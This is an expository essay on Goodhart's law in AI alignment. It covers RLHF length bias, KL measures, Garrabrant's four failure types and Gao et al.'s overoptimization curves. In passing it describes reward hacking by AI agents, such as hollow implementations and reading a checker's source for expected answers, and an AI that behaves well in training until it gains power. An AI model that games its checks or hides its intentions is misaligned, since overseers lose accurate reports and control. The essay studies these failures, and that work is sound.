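# Goodhart's Law in AI Alignment: Measuring How Proxies Fail versus Proving Theorems about It

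## Goodhart's law, reward models and three ways to make the law precise

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart coined it in 1975 while discussing monetary policy, and writers have since applied it to examinations, hospitals, research assessment and machine learning. It matters in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, because developers usually cannot compute or directly observe the quantity they care about, called the true reward. Instead, they train systems to optimize a substitute score, called the proxy reward.

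Researchers have made the law precise in three ways. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the ways a proxy can fail into named kinds, building on Garrabrant's 2017 list. Other researchers proved theorems from mathematical assumptions about proxy rewards. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports experiments at OpenAI that measured how a language model's performance rises and then falls as optimization increases its proxy reward. The approach that made the idea last may not be the one that made it useful to people who train models.

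### From monetary targets to a general adage

In the early 1970s central banks began to guide policy by monetary aggregates, which measure the total money in an economy. Each country tended to choose the aggregate that had shown the most stable relationship with nominal incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. In his own account, *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart acknowledges that the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 would have disturbed them anyway, but he was struck that the breakdowns seemed worst for the aggregates that governments had chosen as targets.

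Goodhart told a conference in Sydney in July 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". A 1990 bibliography from the Reserve Bank of Australia, which hosted the conference, identifies his paper on British monetary management as the first reference to the law. Goodhart meant the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and never expected anyone to use it seriously.

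The best-known wording came two decades later from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. In *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on audit in British universities, she wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was restating Keith Hoskin, who had written about accountability the year before.

Goodhart predicted that a relationship between two variables, such as a money total and national income, tends to weaken when a policymaker relies on it. Strathern's version is about the quality of a single measure, and it leaves out the statistics, the policymaker and the hedge "will tend to". Neither version gives a rate, a threshold or a cause, and neither implies that the goal itself gets worse. For example, a money total could stop predicting inflation while inflation stayed the same. Machine-learning researchers often use the law to mean something stronger, that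 past some point more proxy reward brings less true reward. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimization.

Goodhart's example also combines several causes without separating them. People change their behaviour when policy changes, which is the core of the economist Robert Lucas's critique of policy models from about the same time. Goodhart himself added that officials who have set a target want to show that they met it. And a central bank that picks the best-looking of several correlations should expect it to look worse afterwards, even if nobody reacts, because it looked best partly by luck.

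### Training a language model on human feedback

Goodhart's law applies to language models most directly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that turns people's judgements into a score and then trains the model to raise that score. First, a person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. The WebGPT dataset, which OpenAI collected for long answers to open-ended questions, contains about 19,600 such comparisons.

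The developer then trains a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number, R, meant to predict which answer people prefer. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, used the standard link between scores and choices, the Bradley–Terry model:

P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

The predicted chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer about 73%. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Because this procedure doesn't measure quality itself, the network can rely on any feature that separates preferred answers from rejected ones, including length, which is easy to learn.

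In the last step, the developer optimizes the reward model's score as the proxy reward. In reinforcement learning, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward for moving too far from the starting model. Best-of-n sampling is simpler and leaves the model unchanged. It generates n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. This takes more computation each time the model is used, but it can compete with reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a best-of-64 version of WebGPT outperformed the version trained by reinforcement learning.

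Singhal and colleagues studied reward models that had learned to favour long answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models, which are small and long since superseded, on three datasets. On WebGPT, the correlation between reward and length was 0.72, and PPO lengthened the average answer from 100 tokens (word fragments) to 230. To separate the effect of length from other improvements, they compared rewards within bands of answers 20 tokens wide, and only 2% of the total gain remained. On a dataset of technical questions, 53% remained, though answers there had started close to the length limit, leaving little room to gain reward by lengthening them. When they replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length, simulated judges preferred the resulting WebGPT model to the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained on the real reward model.

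This looks like reward hacking, meaning behaviour that scores well on the proxy while failing at the intended task, but the case is less clear than it appears from the numbers. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) defines length bias as a product of spurious correlations in the training data, while *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often prefer detailed answers, which tend to be longer, and sometimes ask for long ones. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT comparisons by length, the reward model's correlation with length fell to −0.13, but its accuracy in predicting human choices also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance, so much of what the model had learned about preferences seems to have been length.

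### How far optimization moves a model

To say that a proxy fails under "too much" optimization, one needs a unit for the amount. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized model, π, and the starting model, π₀:

KL(π‖π₀) = average, over answers y drawn from π, of log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

To compute the divergence, we draw many answers from the optimized model, divide each answer's new probability by its original probability, and average the natural logarithms of these ratios. The result is measured in nats and is zero if the two models are identical. If optimization only restricted the model to the best-scoring tenth of its answers, each surviving answer would become ten times as probable, and the divergence would be log 10, or about 2.3 nats.

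For best-of-n sampling a short calculation gives the figure without any measurement. Rank all the answers the starting model might write by proxy reward, and give each a percentile u between 0 and 1. A single random answer is equally likely to fall at any percentile. The best of n answers falls near the top, with probability density n·uⁿ⁻¹, and that density is also the factor by which selection has made an answer at percentile u more probable. The divergence is therefore the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹), which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. For the best of n draws the average of log u is −1/n, so:

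KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With n = 1,000 this is about 5.9 nats, and with n = 60,000 it is about 10.0. Using sixty times as many samples adds only roughly four nats, which is why OpenAI describes the method as suitable only for small amounts of optimization.

The formula rests on an assumption that many of its users did not state. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound on the true divergence and can be far too high. For example, if a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other, sampling can at most pick the better one every time. The true divergence therefore never exceeds log 2, about 0.7 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when n² times the probability of the most likely answer is far below 1. This condition should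 hold easily for answers of a hundred tokens but will fail for answers to a yes-or-no question.

KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning reaches a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n sampling before either the improvement or the decline appears. They also note that some changes to a model increase the divergence, which measures movement in any direction, without affecting any reward.

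### Classifying, proving and measuring the same failure

Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy classifies the length failure by what broke the link between length and quality. The cause could be noise in the proxy (regressional), a move into a range where the old pattern no longer holds (extremal), an intervention that bypasses whatever causes the goal (causal), or another agent working against the measure (adversarial). Gao and colleagues use answer length to illustrate the extremal and causal types. The failure is extremal if longer answers were better throughout the training data and stop being better only at lengths absent from that data. It is causal if informative answers tend to be both long and good, so that padding adds length without adding information. The distinction could matter in practice because comparisons that include very long answers would help with an extremal failure, whereas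 a causal one seems to call for pairs that are equally informative but differ in length.

Proving something about the failure requires a formalization, a definition in mathematics from which theorems follow. Let X be the quality of an answer and Z an undeserved bonus for its length, so that the reward model reports X + Z. Suppose X and Z are independent and follow normal distributions with mean zero. Among answers whose proxy reward is c, the expected quality is then

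c × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

where Var is the variance. If quality and bonus vary equally, half of every point of proxy reward is real. The developer gets less than the score promised, but quality still rises whenever the proxy does, so a bonus of this kind can never produce overoptimization. The result holds for any model of any size as long as the assumptions do, and independence is doubtful here, given that people often like detail. Changing the assumptions can change the conclusion entirely. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that when the error is heavy-tailed, with extreme values more common than any exponential decay allows, some models can earn unlimited proxy reward while being no more useful than the starting model.

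Measurement instead needs an operationalization, a procedure that yields a number in an experiment. One example is the share of the reward gain that remains among answers in the same length band. Overoptimization is harder to measure because it involves the true reward, and asking people to judge enough answers is expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the human judges with a fixed reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose score is the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then fitted curves to the gold reward as KL divergence grew. A similar experiment on length could find the value of n beyond which selecting longer answers no longer earns gold reward. But if the gold reward model also favoured long answers, the experiment would count padding as success. Gao and colleagues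 acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any gap between the labels and what people intend.

### Durable and actionable

Two tests apply to all three approaches. A concept is durable if people still use it with the same meaning after other systems replace the ones it first described. It is actionable if it changes a decision in training or evaluation, such as when to stop or how much data to collect.

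Goodhart's remark has been well known for half a century, but Manheim and Garrabrant observe that wider interpretation has perhaps left the term ambiguous, so on a strict reading it is not durable. A category fails in the same way if later papers use its name for different things. It also fails to change decisions if a team that labels its length problem "causal" then does what it would have done anyway. A theorem stays true, but people can stop using it, and it changes no decision if nobody can check its assumptions on a real reward model. A fitted curve helps directly with deciding when to stop optimizing, but Gao and colleagues obtained theirs from models of the GPT-3 family, and it will last only if other models follow it.

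Even after identifying the length problem precisely, Singhal and colleagues found no countermeasure that worked on all three datasets, though they tried them at every stage of training. Tripling the KL penalty on WebGPT shortened answers from 230 tokens to 120, but the simulated judges then preferred the new model to the ordinary PPO model only 45% of the time.

The approaches also overlap, which makes it harder to credit any one of them. Manheim and Garrabrant attach small mathematical models to their categories, and their model of regressional failure is a proxy equal to the goal plus normally distributed noise. The formula above for expected quality follows from that model. Gao and colleagues prove it in an appendix to their measurement paper, and they also use the four category names to interpret their curves. The horizontal axis of their best-of-n plots comes from a derivation too. Credit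 for a later success should therefore go to the particular name, proof or fitted number that led to it, and one paper may have supplied more than one of these.

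## The view that naming the mechanisms did the lasting work

In December 2017 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), posted *Goodhart Taxonomy* on the forum LessWrong. He argued that Goodhart's law covers at least four different mechanisms by which a proxy can fail. The post contains short models, everyday examples and suggested remedies, but no theorems or experiments. One view is that distinguishing the mechanisms was enough to make the law last. On this view, anyone who can tell them apart can look for a remedy that fits, and the distinctions remain useful as AI systems change because they don't refer to any particular kind of system.

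Nobody seems to have published this argument in full. It is a reconstruction from Garrabrant's post, his later paper with David Manheim, and MIRI's explanation of why it works on concepts, and it goes further than any of them.

### Four mechanisms and their remedies

Garrabrant writes V for the true goal and U for the proxy. In the regressional case, U = V + X, where X is noise. Selecting for a high U selects for both a high V and a high X, so the selected option's true value is predictably lower than its score. His example is height as a proxy for basketball ability. Height helps, but the best player of the day was 6 feet 3 inches tall, and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not be as good.

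The remedy for regressional error is mostly to keep optimizing the proxy. When the noise is independent and normal, as in the earlier example of the length bonus, the option with the highest score is still the best bet. A proxy that follows the goal more closely will shrink the gap between score and true value. Anyone who also needs an unbiased estimate of the result can optimize one proxy and then check another whose error is independent, as researchers do when they set aside test data.

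Extremal failure can look similar from outside but calls for the opposite response. Cases where the proxy is extreme may differ in kind from the ordinary cases where people observed the correlation. Because extreme cases are rare, they can all be bad without weakening the overall correlation much. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, owed his height to a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. Garrabrant also imagines drawing more and more points and keeping the one with the highest proxy value. Eventually the limits of what is possible determine which point wins, and the correlation no longer matters. He advises choosing an option with a high proxy value, but not one far outside the range in which people learned the proxy. One method, quantilization, picks at random from some top fraction of the options instead of taking the best one. In RLHF, developers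 subtract a penalty for moving far from the starting model for a similar purpose.

In the causal case, U and V are correlated because V causes U or because something else causes both. Raising U directly then does not change V, as when someone who wants to be taller notices that tall people are good at basketball and takes up the sport. Garrabrant's test for this case is whether the problem appears only when one acts to raise the proxy, and not when one selects cases where it is already high. The remedy is to choose among existing options, or to check that the proxy causes the goal before trying to raise it. Garrabrant could not think of a good example from AI in 2017, but padded answers, which earn reward for length without gaining content, have arguably become one since.

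Adversarial failure requires another agent with a different goal. If that agent knows which proxy someone is optimizing, it has a reason to make high proxy values coincide with whatever it wants. For example, aspiring professional players might lie about their height. Garrabrant also includes the AI that behaves well in training only because it does not yet have the power to do otherwise. He thinks adversarial failure is the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law, and he has the least to suggest against it. One idea is to keep the proxy secret, which may work on employees but probably not on a superintelligence. The other is to choose a proxy so simple, and optimize it so hard, that adversaries have almost no control over the outcome, but he stresses that this is not a good plan.

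These remedies conflict, which is the best argument that naming the mechanisms has practical value. Someone worried about extremal failure should avoid optimizing a simple proxy very hard. Garrabrant's example is a plan to reach Mars as fast as possible, which may leave a saboteur no room to interfere but will probably involve accelerations that no human can survive. A developer who knows only the adage expects the proxy to fail but can't tell whether to keep selecting the top-scoring answer or to stop short of it.

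### What Manheim and Garrabrant changed

In their 2018 paper, Manheim and Garrabrant restated the list in terms of a regulator, meaning anyone who steers a system by a metric, and separated selection from intervention. Selection, which means keeping only the states whose metric exceeds some threshold, can lead to regressional and extremal failures. Causal failure requires intervention, which means the regulator changes the system. For example, building many windmills can slow the wind enough to invalidate the wind model that justified building them, even if the model was originally right.

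They also divided every kind of failure except the regressional kind into subtypes. Extremal failure can come from a model that was too simple, such as a curve fitted in a range where its missing terms were small. It can also come from a change of regime, as when a wind gauge reads too low above its design limit. More careful study of the ordinary range could repair the simple model but would not reveal the change of regime. Causal failure can come from acting on a shared cause of the goal and the metric, on something between them in the causal chain, or on the metric alone. For example, coaching pupils in exam technique acts on a shared cause of their scores in two tests, and altering their marks acts only on the metric.

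Adversarial failures divide according to whether the regulator supplied the incentive. In a cobra effect, named after a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them, the regulator's reward changes what the agent wants. In adversarial misalignment the agent has its own goal from the start and exploits the regulator's choice of metric. Manheim and Garrabrant give a small model of this, with R for the regulator and A for the agent:

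M_R = G_R + X and M_A = G_A × X

The regulator's metric, M_R, is its goal plus an error X. The agent sees this and selects states where its own goal, G_A, multiplied by X is high. If X is independent noise with mean zero, this product has no correlation with G_A across all states, so the agent's selection looks harmless until the regulator keeps only the states where M_R is high. X tends to be positive in those states, and when X is positive, a high product usually means a high G_A, so the states the regulator keeps tend to serve the agent's goal.

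The paper is more precise than the post, but it leaves out the remedies, the practical half of the original. It also concedes in a note that the categories do not match what Goodhart and others who proposed similar laws first discussed.

### MIRI's case for clearer concepts

MIRI explained its reasons for this kind of work in November 2018. In *2018 update our new research directions*, Nate Soares (2018) called the aim "deconfusion", meaning becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example is infinity, which confused him at ten as much as it had confused the best mathematicians of 1700. By twenty he was no longer confused, although he was a worse mathematician than they were, because he could learn the coherent concepts that later mathematicians had worked out.

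Soares thinks this is urgent because people can build powerful AI without understanding it, much as evolution produced human brains without any model of what it was doing. The stronger the optimization, the more precisely people need to state what they are aiming it at, and "precisely naming a problem is half the battle". The taxonomy is a good example of such naming. A reader can learn it in minutes from four basketball examples, and can then notice when two people arguing about Goodhart's law mean different things by it.

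Soares only partly supports the reconstructed case, though. One of his historical examples is Michael Faraday, who recorded his electromagnetic discoveries in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams because he could not formalize the intuition behind them. James Clerk Maxwell later put them into three lines of mathematics, and Soares thinks the field could build quickly because of that formalization and how easily it could be passed on. On his account, plain distinctions would be a step toward mathematics. His list of MIRI's conceptual successes includes logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, but not the Goodhart taxonomy, which was then less than a year old.

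### Objections and replies

A later forum post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, raises three objections. The most damaging is that regressional Goodhart may not be Goodhart's law at all. In the basketball example, seven-footers are still better on average than players who are 6 feet 3 inches tall. Height was a decent but imperfect measure before anyone selected on it, and it is no worse at the top of the range. If "regressional" only means that people cannot perfectly optimize what they cannot perfectly measure, the point is obvious, and the post suggests reserving the word "Goodhart" for failures beyond this unavoidable error.

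Manheim and Garrabrant treat the unavoidability of regressional failure as a reason to include it, and call it the most fundamental kind. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) offers a better reply. It takes a goal and an error that are jointly normal, with the goal varying more than the error, and selects only the cases whose proxy exceeds a threshold m. As m rises, the expected goal rises without limit, but the correlation between proxy and goal among the selected cases falls towards zero, in proportion to 1/m. The paper calls this outcome benign. The proxy gets worse at ranking the selected cases, but selecting by it still finds cases where the goal is high. The forum post had already pointed out the fall in correlation, but expressed doubt that Garrabrant had it in mind. That seems right, since he describes the gap between score and value and doesn't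 mention correlation among the selected cases.

The complaint that "adversarial" is too broad has held up better. The post's author came to accept the category but still wanted to divide it, for example by separating a reward whose maximum is in the wrong place from one that misleads the agent along the way. In one case, an agent that a coworker was training to cross a room learned to walk out of bounds at once, because ending the episode carried no penalty and staying in it risked negative reward. Executives who inflate reported earnings to collect a bonus are corrupting the information that reaches the people who pay them, which looks like another kind of problem.

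Manheim replied in the comments that the 2018 paper had already described the adversarial kind as less clear than the others. He had since tried to classify multi-agent failures in another paper, with less success than he had hoped. He mainly concluded that every such failure is one of the single-agent failures, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. If so, calling a failure "adversarial" identifies who caused it but not how it works, which a developer needs to know to choose a remedy.

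*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes an agent that shifts effort towards whatever a fixed evaluation covers from one that makes its outputs harder for the evaluator to assess. Widening the evaluation helps with the first agent, but the second could undo the improvement by degrading the evaluation further. The paper's account of the second agent is conjecture. If the distinction is sound, though, the label "adversarial" is too broad because it combines two problems that need different treatment, which is the fault Garrabrant found in "Goodhart's law".

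The remaining objection is that some of the four kinds are statistical while the adversarial kind refers to agents, so nobody can show that the kinds are separate or that they cover everything. The post's author partly withdrew this objection after deciding that no single formalism captures the phenomenon and that a mixed list may be the best anyone can do. Garrabrant had claimed only that there were "at least" four kinds. The overlap is harder to excuse if labels are meant to guide the choice of remedy, because one failure may then have two labels that call for conflicting remedies.

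### Classifying by the mistaken belief

A typology developed at the research group Convergence Analysis avoids mixing agents with statistics. Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* treats every Goodhart problem as a mistake about the causal relations between an intervention, a target and a measurement. It sorts these mistakes by which of three layers of a causal diagram is wrong. A structural error gets the variables or arrows wrong, as when drug developers targeted the amyloid plaques of Alzheimer's disease, which may be only a symptom. A functional error gets the shape of a relationship wrong, as in the belief that a little alcohol is better for health than none. An error about randomness gets a distribution wrong, for example by treating accident severities as thin-tailed when very severe accidents are fairly common.

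Mateusz crosses these with three reasons for the error. The agent may have learned the wrong thing, the world may have changed since, or the agent's own action may have broken the relationship. This gives nine cells in a single vocabulary, with an adversary counted as one way the world can change. The scheme also leads to the same advice to carry on in the regressional case, because noise that is only added to the target does not change which intervention is best.

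Mateusz's account is so broad that almost any false belief qualifies. Its examples of functional error include the idea that planets move in circles, which nobody was using as a target. Mateusz suggests that the reasons for error might guide remedies but does not work any out, so Garrabrant's post is still more useful to someone who wants to know what to do next.

Krakovna and Kumar (2019), in *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law*, kept the four kinds and matched them to the "specification" part of another classification of safety problems, which covers defining a system's purpose. Majka and El-Mhamdi instead classify by outcome. Alongside "benign", they have "no Goodhart", "weak", where the expected goal stays below its maximum, and "strong", where it falls to its minimum. A developer can use these classes to judge whether more optimization will help, but not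 to work out what to repair.

Their definitions are mathematical, but papers already use the names differently. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls it benign when the goal has a heavier tail than the error. For independent errors, Majka and El-Mhamdi classify a heavy-tailed goal with a light-tailed error as having no Goodhart effect.

### How recent papers use the names

Many people still first encounter Goodhart's law through Garrabrant's four categories. LessWrong's reference page on *Goodhart's law* uses them to explain the law, and the EA Forum lists his post as further reading. Research papers that cite the taxonomy don't always use its categories. Of seven such papers from 2025 and 2026, two use all four categories, two use one each, and three cite the taxonomy only for the general law or for the fact that variants exist. Most of these papers came from searches for the category names,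 so the share that uses the categories is probably lower across the literature.

Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) make the fullest use of the taxonomy in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*. They built a detector for reward hacking in records of AI agents doing command-line tasks, and in a closing discussion they apply the four kinds to the exploits in their dataset. Writing a hollow implementation to satisfy the checking program counts as extremal, and reading the checker's source code to extract the expected answers counts as adversarial. Their causal example, which is close to Garrabrant's, is that tests are a symptom of good code, so a model does not improve the code just by adding passing tests.

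Belenky and colleagues' definition of regressional Goodhart departs from Garrabrant's. They define it as a correlation that degrades under optimization pressure, and their example is speed and code quality, which diverge when an agent pushes hard for speed. In Garrabrant's model, the proxy remains the goal plus the same noise however hard one selects, and more selection still helps. He classifies a relationship that breaks at high intensity as extremal. *The Compliance Gap* (2026), which studies AI systems that promise to follow instructions about process and then don't, makes the same slip when it presents a theorem as a case of regressional Goodhart and explains the term as a correlation that breaks at the optimum. The slip matters because the two kinds call for opposite responses. A reader who took the label from either paper and the remedy from Garrabrant would keep optimizing when he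 advises holding back.

*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) derives a formula for how an agent's behaviour shifts once it knows how its reports will be scored, and calls the result a quantitative instance of causal Goodhart. Under Garrabrant's definitions, an agent that responds to a known metric seems to fit adversarial Goodhart instead. But Manheim and Garrabrant describe the ordinary cobra effect as a form of causal Goodhart, so the label is defensible. The doubt arises because the categories overlap.

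*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, uses the four kinds most carefully. It treats them as candidate labels and applies one only where there is support for the corresponding mechanism. For instance, a successful jailbreak does not by itself show that the failure is adversarial, and according to the survey, that reading loses support if the difference in behaviour disappears once researchers control for evaluator error or an ordinary shift in the data. Even so, its table of examples lists Gao and colleagues' experiments under "regressive", although purely regressional error with normal noise cannot make the true reward fall.

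The other three papers don't use the taxonomy's categories. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) cites the taxonomy, alongside Goodhart, as a source for the adage itself. Majka and El-Mhamdi credit the taxonomy with separating cases but describe it as "not fully formalising the problem", and then introduce their own classes. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) mention it in one sentence of *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*.

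The names have lasted better than their meanings. "Causal" has kept most of its sense, but in two of the four papers that use any category, "regressional" has shifted towards the meaning of a neighbouring category. There is even less evidence that the names change decisions. Belenky and colleagues write that each kind implies a different mitigation, but they list none. They trained their detector on whether the agent in each record received a reward, whether it got the reward through an exploit, and whether someone had told it to hack. They leave labelling the records by Goodhart category to future work. Cross and colleagues do recommend limiting optimization with quantilizers, Garrabrant's remedy for extremal failure, but they take the method from a 2016 paper by Taylor and argue that it is needed from their own theorems.

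## The view that measurement made the idea usable

Someone who has diagnosed extremal Goodhart knows to limit optimization but not where to stop. The case for measurement is therefore that Goodhart's law became useful to people who train models once researchers could estimate how far a particular reward model can be optimized before results get worse, and how much a better reward model would help.

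Most of the evidence comes from one paper, which Gao and colleagues released in October 2022 and presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning the following year. Developers have since replaced the GPT-3 models it studied, so its numbers are out of date. The argument now depends on whether its method and the shape of its curves were worth keeping.

### A decline that human raters had already seen

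*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reported that true reward rises and then falls two years before Gao and colleagues did. The researchers, at OpenAI, had trained language models to summarize Reddit posts. To find out how far they could push a reward model, they trained a range of models against an early version of it with different KL penalties. Labellers then compared the results with summaries written by the people who had written the posts. Light optimization improved the summaries. With stronger optimization, the labellers' preferences fell short of the reward model's predictions, and eventually summaries with higher scores tended to be worse.

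The same thing happened with ROUGE, an automatic score for how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary. When Stiennon and colleagues used ROUGE to pick the best of up to 2,048 summaries, quality peaked sooner and much lower than when they used a reward model. ROUGE also became less accurate even when no one was optimizing for it. It matched labellers' judgments about 57% of the time on summaries from models that had only imitated human examples, but about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from the better models trained on human feedback.

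These results showed that overoptimization affects real human preferences, but they gave no way to predict it. Each measurement also took a lot of human work. Labellers spent thousands of hours on the training comparisons, and researchers had to train and monitor them. Even then, labellers agreed with researchers only 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%).

Measuring a whole curve takes far more human judgements than comparing two models, as a rough calculation shows. If people prefer one model's answers about half the time, the standard error of an estimate from N judgements is 0.5/√N. Reducing it to one percentage point takes 2,500 judgements. A ten-point curve for each of eight reward models would take 200,000, about three times as many as the 64,832 comparisons in the summarization dataset. Neighbouring points on a curve might differ by less than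 a percentage point, in which case even 200,000 judgements would be too few.

### A reward model in place of people

To avoid this cost, Gao and colleagues used their gold reward model in place of people. It was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained to follow written instructions. The reward model had learned from human comparisons, but within the experiment its score was correct by definition.

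Gao and colleagues generated pairs of answers with the starting language model and always labeled the one with the higher score from the gold reward model as preferred. They held back a tenth of the 100,000 comparisons for testing and trained the proxies, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They excluded two even smaller proxies that did little better than chance. They recorded the gold reward while optimizing against each proxy, both by best-of-n sampling and by PPO. All the scores were shifted so that the starting model averaged zero, and the gold reward was scaled to a variance of one.

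One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 answers, the one that scored highest on a 12-million-parameter proxy was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100, a description of a tornado, had a much higher proxy score, 0.90, and a lower gold score, −0.34. But the best of 30,000, a remark about potholes, did well on both, with 0.95 and 0.55. Results for single prompts are erratic like this, and the clean rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts.

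Estimating those averages would take an enormous number of samples if every best-of-n trial started afresh. Gao and colleagues used a method that draws one large batch of answers, ranks them by proxy score and calculates how often each would rank first in a random group of n. OpenAI explains the method in its post on Goodhart's law. For example, four answers form six pairs. The top answer ranks first in three of the pairs, the second in two, the third in one and the bottom answer in none. The estimated gold reward for n = 2 is therefore the weighted average of the four gold scores, with weights 3/6, 2/6, 1/6 and 0. The same batch gives an estimate for every other n up to the batch size.

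### Two formulas for the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues described the results in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence. For small changes to a model, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the change, so d behaves more like an ordinary distance. For the gold reward R, they found:

Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β are fitted to the data and differ between the two methods and between reward models. Roughly, α determines how quickly gold reward rises, and β determines how quickly the gains give way to losses. Gao and colleagues associate α with regressional failure and β mainly with extremal failure.

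The best-of-n curve is a parabola. Its slope is α − 2βd, which is zero at

d = α/(2β)

The gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/(2β) as the maximum score.) The reward returns to zero at d = α/β, twice the distance of the peak.

For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β. It is zero when log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at

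d = exp(α/β − 1)

At this distance the bracket in the formula equals β, so the gold reward is βd. The gains disappear when log d = α/β, or d = exp(α/β), which is e (about 2.7) times the peak distance.

Suppose that α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n sampling, values chosen for easy arithmetic and not taken from the paper. The gold reward peaks at 1 when d = 2, or 4 nats, which by the earlier formula for KL divergence corresponds to the best of about 147 answers. It falls only to 0.95 at n = 1,000 and is still 0.66 at n = 60,000. The whole gain would disappear at about 24 million answers per prompt.

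For reinforcement learning, suppose α = 0.6 and β = 0.2. The gold reward then peaks at 1.48 when d = e², or about 7.4, where the divergence is 55 nats. The gains are gone at d = e³, or about 20, where the divergence is 403 nats. (In OpenAI's real tasks, such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached only about 10 nats before the true reward began to fall.) It is easier to reach these distances by accident than to draw the 24 million samples. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. A run about 2.7 times as long as the one that reached the peak would therefore lose all the gains.

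Dividing distance and gain by their values at the peak removes α and β from both formulas. At c times the peak distance, the share of the peak gain that remains is c(2 − c) for best-of-n sampling and c(1 − log c) for reinforcement learning.

| Distance relative to the peak | Best-of-n sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 85% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 89% |
| 2 | 0% | 61% |
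| 2.7 | worse than the starting model | 0% |

If the formulas hold, a developer doesn't need to find the peak exactly. Stopping reinforcement learning at half the ideal distance loses only 15% of the available gain, and going 50% past it loses 11%.

### Predicting results before seeing them

A formula with two adjustable numbers can fit many different hump-shaped curves, so a good fit alone is weak evidence. Gao and colleagues put their formula for best-of-n sampling to a better test. They chose it when they had data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. They report that it predicted the new results accurately.

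That prediction was made in advance, which is rare among claims about Goodhart's law. But it extrapolated less far than the sixtyfold increase in n suggests. The original data reached d = 2.4, and the new experiment reached d = 3.2, about 30% further.

The formula for reinforcement learning is less well supported. Gao and colleagues tested how well it extrapolated from low to high divergence, but they had already seen the data when they chose it. It also can't be right close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) solves that problem, but the new version extrapolated much worse. A power law needed a third parameter, and its best fits had small exponents, which made it nearly the same as the logarithm. They settled on the formula because it worked over the range they measured, without having a reason to expect that form.

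### Decisions the measurements could inform

The clearest practical result is that both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, roughly with the logarithm of its parameter count. Gao and colleagues found this while holding the language model at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons. In reinforcement learning, α barely changed, so they could hold it constant and attribute the benefit of size to a falling β. A developer could in principle train several small reward models, extend the trend and predict the peak for a larger one before training it.

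The benefit could be large, because the peak depends exponentially on α/β. In the example above, reducing β from 0.2 to 0.15 doubles the peak gold reward, from 1.48 to about 3. The same sensitivity makes the peak's position hard to predict. Overestimating β by 10% would put the predicted peak at 32 nats instead of 55. A developer who stopped at 32 nats would still get 97% of the available gain, because the curve is flat near its top.

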